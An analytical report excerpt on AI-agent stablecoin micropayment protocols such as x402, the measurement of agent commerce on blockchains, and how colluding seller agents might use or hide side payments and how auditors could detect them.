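Hodge applied three screens to find likely commerce, removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. About half of the value, $25.6 million, remained. Further tests attributed 0.6% to 7.5% of that commerce to agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million.

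These screens are simpler than the value test and produce different errors. The lnpay cluster would probably pass them, because its 337 wallets look like 337 buyers to anyone who doesn't trace their funding, while an honest specialist with six customers would fail. So it is more or less a coincidence that both methods discard about half of the value.

Bitquery did not use a list of facilitators, so its $2.59 billion total included transfers through a contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Bitquery points out that this single contract accounted for 88% of the money. On Base alone, Bitquery counted 9.7 million payments worth $35.9 million. Jin and colleagues, who used a list, counted 11.64 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August, worth only $639,049. The periods differ a little, but the counting rule probably explains most of the gap in value.

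Bitquery also found that one wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days. The receiving address had sent only six transactions, and the money had neither gone back to the payer nor moved on to anyone else. Unless the two addresses shared a funder, the value test would leave these payments unattributed. They could be anything from a very busy customer's purchases to an operator moving its own money.

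Chainalysis interprets the traffic more optimistically. In late 2025, the median wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before it paid for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes, and about 90% of qualifying active wallets got another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work. They may be, but a script that fills a set of wallets, starts them immediately and tops them up each week would improve both numbers, so neither can be used to distinguish real demand from wash trading.

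The Chainalysis total is also hard to reconcile with the others. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, gives the more exact figure of 138.5 million by the end of September. But the settlements that Ling and colleagues counted up to 23 June and those that Jin and colleagues counted in the 30 days to early August already total more than 148 million. Chainalysis must be leaving out payments that the academic researchers include.

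All three firms gain if clients think agent payments need monitoring. Hodge ends by calling for "agentic compliance", and Bitquery ends by advertising its own data service. But a firm that sells monitoring gains little by describing the market as tiny, which makes the low estimates from TRM Labs and Bitquery a bit more credible. Ling and colleagues, who work at universities, reach a similar conclusion by a more careful method.

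### One controller or several

The value test and the screens for self-payment check whether the same party is on both sides of a payment. Collusion involves at least two parties with separate money, so when one colluder pays another, the money leaves the payer's control. Under the value test, that is a sign of possible independent trade, so most payments between colluders should fall in the unattributed tier. Ling and colleagues did not look for collusion, so this is an inference, but a small invented payment graph can test it.

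In the earlier arrangement, A serves all the search customers and pays B $40 a day, disguised as 4,000 one-cent searches. This example adds a third seller, C, which invents its customers. All three sellers appear in the public catalogue, and each has a different funder. One day's ledger contains 20,000 one-cent payments.

| Payments | From | To | Value | Where the money goes next | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
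| 10,000 | Independent customers | A | $100 | A keeps it | Unattributed |
| 4,000 | A's buying wallet | B | $40 | B keeps it | Unattributed |
| 6,000 | Wallets that C's funder filled | C | $60 | All of it returns to C's funder | Fictitious |

The test detects C but gives A's payoff to B the same label as the customers' purchases, so $40 of the $140 in the unattributed tier is the proceeds of collusion. The payoff would also count towards the lower figure for independent trade, because B is a catalogued service with no known link to A.

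Hodge's screens would instead exclude the $40, because B has only one buyer. That suits a researcher measuring ordinary commerce, but an auditor looking for collusion would lose the best evidence in the graph.

Suppose instead that A and B both charge one cent, split the customers and pay each other nothing. The graph then has no arrow between them, and the value test detects nothing because every payment is a real purchase by a real customer. Any evidence of collusion is in the prices.

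A and B could also take turns. On Monday, A serves the customers and pays B $40. On Tuesday, B serves them and pays A $40, which completes a loop. The rules that Ling and colleagues use leave both payments unattributed because A and B have separate funders. An auditor who relied on loops alone might treat A and B as one operator and record a cartel as wash trading.

The inference fails if the colluders share funds. If A and B set up a joint wallet and use it to fund the wallets that pay them both, the common-funder rule could put A, B and these wallets in one cluster. The payoffs would then count as internal, so the internal tier could hide a cartel. Ling and colleagues report no sign of such a cartel, but their test could not distinguish one from a single firm with two shops.

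An auditor looking for collusion can still use the clusters to search for payments from one seller's cluster to a competitor's. Such payments might stand out on Base. Ling and colleagues found that almost all x402 addresses either only pay or only receive, and money rarely flows in both directions between the same two addresses.

A payment between two sellers is a reason to investigate collusion but doesn't prove it, because an agent that sells market reports, for example, has good reason to buy searches from another seller. The auditor must also show that the two compete. Among the 40 busiest sellers, the typical pair had no paying addresses in common, which suggests that many of them did not compete for the same customers.

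The search would also have to include payments made outside x402. A can send B the $40 as a plain USDC transfer. Anyone could see that transfer on the ledger, but it would not be among the 136.7 million settlements.

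## Payments that are batched, settled privately or encrypted

An auditor can count agent payments and see their amounts only if each payment is a separate transfer on the ledger. By late 2026, x402 and MPP sellers could settle thousands of payments as a single total, and several companies were developing ways to hide transfers altogether. These options exist mostly to save fees and protect business secrets, but each one removes evidence that an auditor could use against colluders.

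### One deposit and many vouchers

A payment channel lets a buyer and a seller settle many payments with a few ledger entries. x402 has had one since May 2026, when d'Argent, Roscoe and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*, announced it. Suppose an agent plans to make 10,000 calls to a weather service at $0.001 each. Following the steps in x402's *Batch Settlement*, the payments would go like this:

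1. The agent signs a $10 deposit, and the facilitator submits it to an escrow contract on the ledger.
2. The agent attaches a voucher to each request. A voucher is a signed promise to pay a running total, so the first is for $0.001, the second for $0.002 and the last for $10.
3. The seller's server checks the signature and answers without waiting for the ledger.
4. Every so often, the seller submits the latest voucher to the contract. One transaction can include vouchers from many buyers.
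5. A separate transaction moves the money to the seller's address. The agent can get back anything it has not spent.

The ledger would show 10,000 ordinary x402 payments of $0.001 as separate transfers, but a batch of them appears as one claim for $10. An outsider can probably still tell which buyer paid which seller, but not the price per call, because 5,000 calls at $0.002 would give the same total. An outsider also couldn't tell from the totals that a seller had cut its price from 1 cent to 0.9 cents. Knowing the advertised price doesn't help much either, because x402 lets a seller charge less on any call.

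The number of ledger entries also depends on the buyer's settings. By default, the software deposits five times the price of one call, which here is half a cent, so the agent would need about 2,000 deposits to make its 10,000 calls. A buyer who batches payments to save fees will probably deposit more at a time.

Deposits can also mislead researchers. They can use the same kind of signed authorization as an ordinary x402 payment, so a count of authorized transfers would record the $10 deposit as one $10 purchase. Xiong and colleagues treat that count as an upper bound on the number of x402 payments. This was reasonable for their data, which ended two days after the announcement, but the count may be lower than the true number once one deposit can cover 10,000 payments.

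MPP's sessions on the Tempo blockchain work much the same way. In an example from MPP's *Sessions*, a language model costs $0.000025 per token (a word or part of one), and the buyer signs a new voucher for each chunk of the answer. A $10 deposit covers 400,000 tokens. Tempo says a session needs only two transactions on the ledger, one to open it and one to settle it.

The seller can settle more often and chooses the schedule, but the buyer never receives it. The buyer's receipts contain a channel identifier rather than a transaction identifier, so even the buyer can't match an individual purchase to a ledger entry.

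### Netting across many parties

Circle's Gateway Nanopayments service keeps more off the public record because it nets payments across all its users. As Circle describes it, a buyer deposits USDC once, then signs an authorization for each purchase. The seller or its facilitator passes the authorization to Circle, which locks the money, and the seller delivers immediately.

A program periodically adds up each user's gains and losses and submits one transaction that updates all the balances. It runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering the program.

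If agent A buys $10 of searches from B, and B buys $10 of reports from A, the two payments cancel out. The batch may then leave no record of either payment, although the agents' deposits and withdrawals remain public.

Netting can even disguise a side payment as ordinary sales. In the earlier example, customers pay seller A $100 a day for 10,000 searches, and A pays its rival B $40 to stay out of the market. Suppose all these payments fall in one batch.

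| | Customers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay A | −$100 | +$100 | |
| A pays B | | −$40 | +$40 |
| Net change on the ledger | −$100 | +$60 | +$40 |

The last row would be the same if customers had bought 6,000 searches from A and 4,000 from B. To an auditor, both competitors would appear to have customers, although B served nobody. The $40 payment would be easier to spot in a later batch without any customer payments to A, because A's balance would then drop by exactly as much as B's rose.

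Circle says the smallest practical payment is a millionth of a dollar with batching, compared with about one cent when each payment settles separately. The service is live and supports 11 blockchains. A user can deposit on one and withdraw on another, so an auditor also has to match the deposit to the withdrawal across blockchains.

Circle also runs a conventional x402 facilitator, which puts every payment on the ledger, so a seller's choice between these two products determines whether the public can see its individual sales.

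### Transfers on a company's own books

An exchange or wallet company that holds tokens for its customers often pools them at its own addresses. When one customer pays another, the company can update their balances in its database without a transaction on the ledger. If A and B both have accounts with the company, A can send B the $40 this way.

Stripe's *MPP* leaves part of the payment trail public. An agent can pay by card, which leaves no public record, or send stablecoins to a deposit address that Stripe creates for the seller. Anyone can see the stablecoin transfer, but Stripe then converts the money and credits it to the seller's private balance. A seller can also create new deposit addresses as often as it likes, so outsiders may find it hard to add up its income.

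Routers, which pass agents' payments on to other services, can also hide from outsiders which service an agent used if the ledger lists the router as the payee. Hodge found that when payments for AI services picked up again in mid-2026, they went through a router instead of a single storefront.

### Encrypted transfers

Some blockchains can hide the transfer itself. On Zcash, for example, a fully shielded transfer hides the sender, recipient and amount. The network must still stop people from spending money they don't have, so the sender attaches a zero-knowledge proof. Roughly, this proves that the sender owns the money, has not already spent it and is not creating any more, without revealing the underlying data.

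The companies behind agent payments plan to hide less than this. Tempo's design uses Zones, private blockchains that run alongside its public one. If A used a Zone to pay B, the public would see the following, according to Tempo:

1. When A deposits $40, A's address, the token and the amount are public. The recipient inside the Zone is encrypted.
2. Payments inside the Zone are visible only to the two parties and the Zone's operator.
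3. When B withdraws the money, the withdrawal is public, but the Zone address that sent it is hidden.

If an unusual amount, such as $40.17, enters a Zone and the same amount leaves a minute later, an outsider can guess that the two transfers are connected. Colluders who wait a week and withdraw a different sum would be much harder to catch.

Circle plans encrypted transfers for its blockchain, Arc. Everstake (2026), a company that runs blockchain infrastructure, reports that the transfers would hide amounts but leave the sender's and receiver's addresses visible. That would suit a collusion auditor better than a Zone, because a payment from one competitor to another is a useful lead even without the amount.

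Batching is the more immediate problem for auditors because neither Tempo's Zones nor Arc's privacy features were ready for general use when their developers described them. Zones were on a test network, and Tempo was offering them to selected partners. Arc's *Privacy With Control* (2026) called its features a proposed design in June.

### Who still has the details

Payments that leave the public ledger usually still leave records with private parties.

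| Arrangement | Who can list the individual payments |
|---|---|
| x402 batch settlement | The buyer and seller, if they keep more than the latest voucher |
| MPP session | The seller, whose server records the cost of each item |
| Circle Gateway | Probably Circle, which receives each authorization separately |
| Transfer within an exchange | The exchange |
| Tempo Zone | The Zone's operator |

Even with ordinary x402 payments, the seller and the facilitator know more than the public does. Stantchev (2026) points out in *Hardening x402* that both receive the web address and description, which stay off the ledger, along with a stated reason for the payment. A facilitator may therefore be able to tell a payment for a weather report from one for a web search when the public sees only two identical one-cent transfers.

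*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three largest facilitators handled 71% of x402 traffic as of May 2026, with Coinbase's at 33%. An authority with access to their logs would have a better record than any outsider could assemble from the ledger. With batch settlement, though, a facilitator has a record of the individual payments only if the seller sends it each voucher to check.

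A facilitator's log can also be wrong about what an agent bought, because the agent's signature doesn't cover the resource. Ling, Chen and colleagues show that a buyer can request one resource and use the signed payment to obtain another at the same price, if the seller's software doesn't check. Colluders can falsify the log without this trick, because they write the descriptions themselves. A's $40 payment to B could appear in the log as 4,000 web searches, and perhaps only B's server records would show that no searches took place.

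The logs may also not last, since sellers and facilitators don't advertise how long they keep this text, according to Stantchev. A web address may contain a customer's name or email, so Stantchev built a filter that replaces such details before the agent sends them. On 2,000 artificial examples, its recommended version found about 83% of the personal details. A filter like this would leave most of the description intact, so customers' identities could be protected while auditors still see what the agents buy.

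### A402

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that takes agent payments almost completely off the ledger. The system would also fix another problem with x402, that a seller can take the money and deliver nothing.

In A402, the seller runs each request in an enclave, which encrypts the result with a secret number and produces an incomplete signature for the payment. A second enclave, called the vault, acts for the buyer and approves the payment. The seller must then reveal the secret number to collect the payment, and that number decrypts the result.

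The vault also has an optional private mode. Buyers deposit money in the vault, which opens and closes their payment channels internally. The ledger shows only deposits and combined withdrawals, so an outsider should not be able to tell which buyer used which seller, or how often.

The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests per second, with an average response time of 0.34 to 0.37 seconds. The response time included a simulated delay of 0.2 seconds for the service itself, so real services could be faster or slower. Li and colleagues calculate that 100 requests would cost $3.35 in network fees with ordinary A402 channels or $2.05 with the vault, compared with $95.02 for x402 on Ethereum.

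The x402 figure overstates what most agents pay, because they use cheaper networks. At the average fee in the audit of Base, 100 x402 settlements cost about 26 cents. A402 would also be cheaper on such a network. By the researchers' own measurements, a channel uses less gas than x402 from the third request onwards.

A402's private mode could leave an auditor with less than Circle's Gateway does. The design is meant to stop the vault's operator from reading the enclave's memory, so an operator ordered by a court to produce a list of payments might not have one. The buyer and seller might still have their own records. The design assumes that the enclave hardware is secure, and the researchers leave out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

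### Why honest firms want privacy

Paying suppliers from a known address on a public ledger is close to publishing bank statements, which few firms would do. Suppose a shipping broker's agent buys data on port traffic. A rival that has identified the broker's address can ask data sellers for quotes, note their payee addresses and look for payments from the broker to those addresses. It can then see which suppliers the broker uses, how much it buys from each and when it starts paying a new one.

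*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, warns that an agent's transactions can reveal its owner's intentions, investments and trading strategy. Tempo gives the example of a company that publishes every salary by paying wages in stablecoins. The example is convincing, even though Tempo is selling a privacy product. Hiding sales from rivals could also make a cartel harder to run, because its members couldn't see each other's sales.

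### Viewing keys and zero-knowledge proofs

Selective disclosure is meant to satisfy both firms and auditors. The public sees little or nothing, but chosen people can see or check more.

One tool for this is a viewing key, which lets its holder read an account's hidden transfers but not spend its money. According to *Ethereum Privacy*, users can reveal transactions to an authority with such keys on Zcash and on Tornado Cash, a service that pools deposits to hide who paid whom. With A's key, an auditor could compare A's payments with its invoices and might notice $40 going out every day.

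Arc's planned version would let people query a private contract, and the results would depend on who is asking. An auditor, a compliance team and a trading partner would each see only the part they need.

An auditor can use viewing keys to inspect only the accounts whose owners hand over their keys. A could give the auditor the key to one account and make its side payments from another. Even with the right key, the auditor might see only regular payments to an unfamiliar address, and would need B's key or some other evidence to learn that B owns it. If A and B have separate auditors, each may see a plausible purchase of web searches and have no reason to compare records with the other.

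Zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor check a specific claim without seeing the underlying data. A firm first commits to a fixed version of the data, for example by posting it in encrypted form on the ledger. It then computes a proof that the claim holds for that data, and the auditor's software verifies the proof. Privacy Pools, a service on Ethereum, already lets users prove that their money came from a set of legitimate deposits without revealing which deposit was theirs. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a standard under which an agent could prove, without disclosing its full identity, that a reputable firm had audited it.

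In a collusion case, A could prove that none of its payments last month went to any of B's known addresses. That could be true even if A had paid B at a new address or through an intermediary. A proof about all the money that passed between the two firms would need private data from both, and an auditor would have to check that neither had left out an account.

The auditor must also know what to ask. "A never paid B" is easy to state formally, but an investigator often finds a suspicious pattern only by looking through the payments. If A and B keep their prices high without paying each other, a proof that A never paid B would be valid, and the collusion would continue.

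Someone who can see many firms' payments is better placed to find collusion. If A and B both used the same Tempo Zone, its operator could see A paying B without needing a key from either. But Tempo intends to let anyone set up a Zone, and it suggests that companies run their own for tighter control. A and B could therefore run one together, and no independent party would see the payments inside it.

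## How colluders use payments and what traces they leave

Sellers A and B can collude by both charging one cent, without paying each other. Payments become useful when the group would earn most if some members gave up business, because those members usually want something in return. Economists have worked this out most fully for auctions.

### Bidding rings

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, compared "strong" rings, which can make side payments and keep new bidders out, with "weak" rings, which can't make side payments. They studied sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

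Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, want to rent a powerful computer for a day. The rental is worth $100 to X, $70 to Y and $55 to Z, and the seller won't accept less than $40 (the reserve price). Each agent knows only its own value and thinks the others' values are equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $100.

If the agents compete, each agent's best bid is two-thirds of the way from $40 to its own value. So X bids $80, wins, and gains $20.

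The best a weak ring can do is have all its members bid $40 and let the seller pick a winner at random. This halves the seller's revenue but wastes much of the possible gain, because two-thirds of the time the computer goes to an agent that values it less than X does. X's average gain is a third of $60, or $20, which is no more than it would make by competing.

A strong ring first holds its own auction, called a knockout. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) describes how the knockout winner bids in the real auction and pays the losers equal shares of the difference between its knockout bid and the reserve price. In this example, each member's best knockout bid is halfway between the $40 reserve price and its own value. X bids $70 in the knockout, rents the computer for $40 and pays Y and Z $15 each.

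| | Competition | Weak ring (average) | Strong ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller receives | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| X gains | $20 | $20 | $30 |
| Y gains | $0 | $10 | $15 |
| Z gains | $0 | $5 | $15 |
| Ring's total gain | $20 | $35 | $60 |

The two rings also leave different evidence. Identical bids are easy to notice, and Hendricks and colleagues report that they became much less common after American authorities prosecuted many cases in the mid-twentieth century. A strong ring can make its bids look normal by having the losers submit "phantom" bids that are meant to fail. But the winner has to pay the losers, and a public ledger could record those payments.

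A bidding ring that meets often may not need side payments. Its members can take turns winning, or keep a tally and favour whoever is behind. In some of the models that Hendricks and colleagues survey, patient members who can communicate do as well with promises of future business as with side payments. Agents that meet in thousands of auctions a day could probably do the same, although any messages used to arrange it would also be evidence.

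Asker (2010), in *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, had the records of a real ring. Eleven wholesale stamp dealers rigged auctions, mostly in New York, in a scheme that lasted at least 15 years and ended in 1997. Before each sale, they sent their knockout bids to a taxi driver whom the ring employed as its agent. For one lot, the knockout bids were $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100, and the ring then bought the lot for $6,750. The winner owed money to the two losers who had bid more than $6,750:

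- Of the $750 between $6,750 and $7,500, the winner kept half, and the two losers got $187.50 each.
- Of the $500 between $7,500 and $8,000, the winner kept half, and the $8,000 bidder got the other $250, for a total of $437.50.

The dealers added up these debts and settled them once a quarter. If they had paid on a public ledger, an auditor would have seen a few odd sums every three months, none of which matched a particular sale. A dealer outside the ring eventually alerted the authorities.

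### Compensation through purchases

Cartels that sell goods can compensate a member by buying from it. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how the five main producers of lysine, an additive in animal feed, did this in the early 1990s. Each producer had a sales quota, and any that exceeded it had to buy lysine from those that fell short. The citric acid cartel had a similar "buy-back system". At a meeting in November 1991, its members worked out that Haarmann and Reimer needed to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and it seems to have done so.

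Payments among colluders date back to at least 1926. Under that year's International Steel Agreement, a country that produced more than its quota paid $4 per excess ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short received $2 per missing ton. Harrington and Skrzypacz also list six other recent cartels with some form of transfer based on reported sales, including those in vitamins and food preservatives.

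These schemes gave members a reason to under-report their sales, and some did. Ajinomoto, the largest lysine producer, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that honest reporting can still be in each member's interest if total demand isn't too volatile.

Seller agents could copy the lysine scheme. Suppose A and B agree to charge one cent per search and split the 10,000 daily searches equally. One day, A gets 6,000 customers and B gets 4,000. A then buys 1,000 searches from B at one cent each and uses the results to serve 1,000 of its customers. Each seller runs 5,000 searches at a cost of 0.2 cents per search and makes a profit of $40.

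This is a better disguise than paying for searches that never happen. B really runs the 1,000 searches, so its server logs and any signed proof of delivery would show a genuine sale.

An auditor could still look for two oddities. First, A pays one cent for something it could do itself for 0.2 cents, which makes little sense unless A has run out of capacity. To show this, the auditor needs to know A's costs and capacity, which aren't on the ledger. Second, each seller buys from the other when it has sold more than half of the searches. An auditor who has identified both sellers' addresses could see this pattern on the ledger, as long as the payments settle separately.

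Payments for data would probably be harder to police than payments for searches. Two datasets are rarely alike, so an auditor has no obvious market price to compare the payment with, and a seller can deliver another copy at almost no cost. Computing time is easier to price, but the buyer can claim it needed the extra capacity. Colluders could also use subcontracts, which Hendricks and colleagues mention as a way for bidding rings in procurement auctions to share their gains. An agent that wins a job could hire the losing bidder to do part of it at a generous price.

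### Collusion written into a smart contract

Colluders can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, but they may be able to use a smart contract. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2017) describes a simple version in which all the sellers charge the most that buyers will pay, and each agrees never to serve every buyer. If all the buyers go to one seller, the contract automatically transfers that seller's entire profit to the others.

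Suppose A and B sign such a contract and A then cuts its price from 1 cent to 0.9 cents. A takes all 10,000 searches and makes $70, but the contract sends the $70 to B. A would have kept $40 if it had left its price at 1 cent.

Without the contract, A's restraint depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values the next period's profit relative to this period's. If this factor is low, the threat of a price war won't stop A from taking $70 today. Cong and He conclude that collusion can work at any discount factor with the contract, because the punishment is immediate.

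A working version would be harder to build. A contract can move only money it controls, so A and B would have to leave deposits with it or have their customers pay it directly. It also can't measure their costs, so it would probably have to charge a fixed penalty instead of taking the profit. Any penalty above $30 would make A's price cut unprofitable. But A could serve the extra customers through a second shop with a new address, and the contract couldn't detect that A owned it.

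Cong and He say that this kind of collusion is "easy to detect" and that antitrust law can forbid it. That is plausible if the contract's code contains the rule and the auditor knows the member addresses belong to competitors. They also suggest giving regulators their own node, a computer that helps run the blockchain, with access to some encrypted data. This would help most on private blockchains, since anyone can already read a public one.

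Colluders can also keep the rule out of the contract. *Blockchain Disables Real-World Governance* (Matsushima, 2019) shows that an ordinary escrow is enough. The colluders deposit money that the escrow releases only when all of them sign, and they decide outside the contract who owes what.

For example, X, Y and Z could each deposit $50 before the auction for the computer. After X wins, they all sign a payout of $20 to X and $65 each to Y and Z, which gives each loser its $15. If X refuses to sign, its $50 stays frozen, so X is better off signing. Y or Z might also refuse, to demand a larger share, but Matsushima argues that this won't work if the members repeat the same procedure until they agree.

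The public can see the deposits and the payout but can't confirm what they were for. Matsushima therefore has the stronger argument about detection, at least when colluders take some care. An auditor might still notice three competitors putting equal sums into one escrow before an auction and dividing the money unequally afterwards, but only if the auditor already knows who owns the three addresses and when the auction took place.

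### The birth, life and death of a cartel

In *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2019), the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel examines how blockchains affect a cartel during its birth, life and death.

When a cartel forms, its members may be colluding over a blockchain or using one to collude. The first kind of collusion includes agreements among the people who add blocks to the blockchain or maintain its software. In the second kind, firms may only store shared information, such as their prices, on a blockchain, or they may have smart contracts carry out their agreement. Most collusion among AI agents that make payments would be of the second kind.

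Schrepel describes two effects that help a cartel while it operates on a blockchain. Members can interpret each transaction and check compliance (the visibility effect), but outsiders see only pseudonyms (the opacity effect). In a talk published by the Network Law Review, Schrepel adds that on some blockchains outsiders can read a smart contract only as machine code.

The smart contracts that support a cartel can also break it up, by expelling a member that cheats or by letting a member leave automatically when others start to cheat. Schrepel expects blockchain cartels to be more stable while they last but to collapse faster when conditions turn against them. Customers would benefit from a collapse, but they would find it harder to win compensation in court without an authority's ruling to rely on.

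Schrepel also expects smart contracts to weaken leniency programmes, under which authorities offer milder treatment to cartel members that confess. If members trust the code to enforce the agreement, they have less reason to confess before someone else does.

Such a cartel's contract usually needs an oracle, a service that feeds it facts from outside the blockchain, and a member who controls the oracle can cheat. A cartel of x402 sellers would need an oracle less often, because the ledger already records many of their sales.

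Schrepel advises authorities to start with market prices, then search company premises and seize computers, and only then examine the blockchain. This is good advice for agent markets too, although there the ledger contains many of the prices.

### What each kind of collusion leaves behind

| Kind of collusion | What the ledger shows | What else an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open contract | The contract's code, the members' deposits and any automatic penalties | Who owns the addresses, and what the code does if only machine code is public |
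| Direct side payment | A transfer from one seller's addresses to a competitor's | Who owns the addresses, and evidence that no genuine debt or purchase explains the transfer |
| Disguised purchase | Payments that look like a customer's | Costs, spare capacity, server logs and, ideally, the messages that arranged the deal |
| Tacit collusion | Customers' payments, perhaps at high or steady prices | Costs, refused quotes and an estimate of what each seller would have sold at other prices |

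The first row assumes the contract contains the rule. If the members use a plain escrow instead, the ledger shows little more than it would for a direct side payment.

Tacit colluders need only observe each other's prices and bids, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, so they may never pay each other. If they don't, the evidence of collusion has to come from their pricing.

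### Screens for unusual prices

A price screen is a test for patterns that would be surprising if firms were competing. *Detecting Cartels* lists patterns that might make a buyer suspicious, such as prices that move in parallel or rise for no clear reason.

Robert Porter and Douglas Zona applied a more formal screen to highway contracts on Long Island from 1979 to 1985, in a study that Hendricks and colleagues summarize. They examined 75 road-paving jobs and used each firm's capacity, current workload and location to explain its bids. These factors explained the competitive firms' bids reasonably well, affecting them in the expected directions, but many did not affect the bids of five suspected ring members as expected. A statistical test rejected the idea that both groups set their bids in the same way.

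The result is strong evidence of bid rigging, but the researchers already knew whom to suspect. A court had convicted one of the five firms of rigging a Long Island highway job, and prosecutors had named the other four as co-conspirators. A screen that had to pick five firms out of thousands of sellers without such a lead would produce many more false alarms.

The highway screen also used losing bids, so a version for agent markets would need sellers' quotes as well as the ledger. Steady prices are weak evidence of collusion in this market because a seller can advertise the same price per request for months, whether or not it has competitors.

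### The regret audit

A second test checks whether a seller kept passing up profitable price changes. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) proposed it in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* as a way to audit pricing algorithms without access to their code. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the one replacement price that would have earned the most over all the days with that original price. The extra profit from all these replacements, divided by the total number of days, is the seller's calibrated regret.

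Suppose A and B both charge one cent every day and can change their prices only in steps of a tenth of a cent. A makes $40 a day. At 0.9 cents it would have taken all the customers that day and made $70, so its regret is $30 a day. A may have kept its price up to avoid retaliation, but the audit compares each day's profits with B's price held fixed. It can therefore detect restraint that is profitable only as part of a longer arrangement, even if A and B never exchanged a message or a payment.

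The auditor must consider each price separately. A weaker test would check only whether one fixed price for the whole period would have earned more. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives a case in which two sellers pass the weaker test even though both charge more than the competitive price for a substantial share of the time.

A ledger supplies only some of the inputs for these tests.

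| Input | Needed for | Is it on the ledger? |
|---|---|---|
| Price offered | Both | Only if someone paid it and the payment settled separately |
| Losing bids or refused quotes | Screens that compare bids | No |
| Number of sales at each price | Regret audit | Yes, if payments settle separately and the customers are real |
| Probability with which the seller chose each price | Regret audit | No, but recent prices may give an estimate |
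| Seller's costs | Regret audit and many screens | No |

The auditor must first remove fake customers, perhaps by checking whether the money they spend returns to whoever funded them. Otherwise, a seller that invents 5,000 customers buying at one cent would appear to have high demand at that price.

The auditor has to estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The original audit required sellers to try every possible price at least occasionally. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret that fits the data. But a seller that has charged one cent for a year has no sales data at 0.9 cents, so an honest seller with a fixed price might have trouble passing.

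Costs are the bigger problem, because the auditor usually knows only a range for them. Hartline and colleagues pass a seller if its regret is low for at least one cost in that range. A's true cost is 0.2 cents per search, but if the range extends to 0.8 cents, the auditor must also test that cost. At a cost of 0.8 cents, A would make only $10 a day by charging one cent. Charging 0.9 cents would double its sales but halve its margin, so it would still make $10. Its regret would therefore be zero, and it would pass.

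Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, and settled on prices above the competitive level. The audit caught them when the range of possible costs was narrow and accurate, but passed them when the range extended far above their true cost. An authority would therefore have to investigate what a search costs to run, and the ledger is little help with that.

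A seller that fails the test hasn't necessarily colluded. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), sellers can fail because their algorithms make statistical mistakes or because they have learned collusive strategies. Hartline and colleagues would require all sellers to pass, regardless of why they failed, partly because current American legal theory does not treat collusion without communication as illegal.

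Both approaches can also miss coordination. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, show that bidders can coordinate profitably while each one's own bids look competitive, so tests that examine one bidder at a time may find nothing. Comparing bidders is also unreliable, because in the Ethereum auction data they studied, even the bids of bidders presumed honest often moved together. They recommend that regulators first count the independent decision-makers in a market. In their data, 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 operators.

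## How a public record helps colluders police each other

A and B can keep their price at one cent only if each can check that the other isn't secretly charging less. If neither can check, their agreement may collapse even without an auditor.

### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964) assumed that firms in a concentrated market would like to collude, and developed a theory of why their cartels often fail. He argued that firms have trouble policing their agreement because each knows too little about what the others are doing.

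A firm that openly cuts its price can expect its partners to respond at once, so a cheating firm prefers to offer discounts in private. Its partners then see only that their own sales have fallen, which also happens by chance. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare these partners to a dice player who starts to suspect the die. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when chance would give about 15, could easily be bad luck. But 400 losses out of 1,000 would be almost seven standard deviations above the expected 300, and the player should leave. The player eventually detects the cheating, but loses money in the meantime.

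Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that polices itself when its members see only the market price. Each member chooses how much to produce, and the price can fall because a member overproduced or because demand was weak. Whenever it drops below a set level, they all go back to competing for a while. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a spell of weak demand. The price wars are still necessary, because cheating would be profitable if members did not respond to low prices.

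Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that Stigler described firms that can see each other's quantities but not their prices, whereas Green and Porter's firms see the market price but not each other's quantities. When agent payments settle one by one on a public ledger, a seller can see both prices and quantities, from the amount of each payment and the number of payments to each address, so it has better information than the colluders in either theory.

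### An empty day, with and without a ledger

Cong and He adapt the problem to sellers that set prices. In their model, customers turn up only on some days, and without a blockchain each seller sees only its own customers. Chicago Booth's *What's the Fundamental Value of a Bitcoin?* illustrates this with a mortgage broker who loses business and can't tell whether a rival is poaching customers or fewer people are taking out mortgages.

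To see the effect of a ledger, suppose two identical sellers, A and B, serve customers who arrive on any given day with probability λ and want 10,000 searches. At one cent per search, each seller makes a $40 profit on a day when customers arrive. A can cheat by charging slightly less, since USDC amounts go down to a ten-thousandth of a cent, and take almost the whole $80. The punishment for cheating is a permanent price war in which both sellers charge cost and make no profit.

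Without a ledger, B can react only to a day without customers. If B ignored such days, A could cheat every day, so the price war has to start after the first one, whether or not A cheated. Let V be the value of collusion to each seller at the start of a day, and let δ be the discount factor.

1. With probability λ, customers come, and the seller earns $40 and continues to collude. Otherwise the cartel ends. So V = λ(40 + δV), which gives V = 40λ/(1 − λδ).
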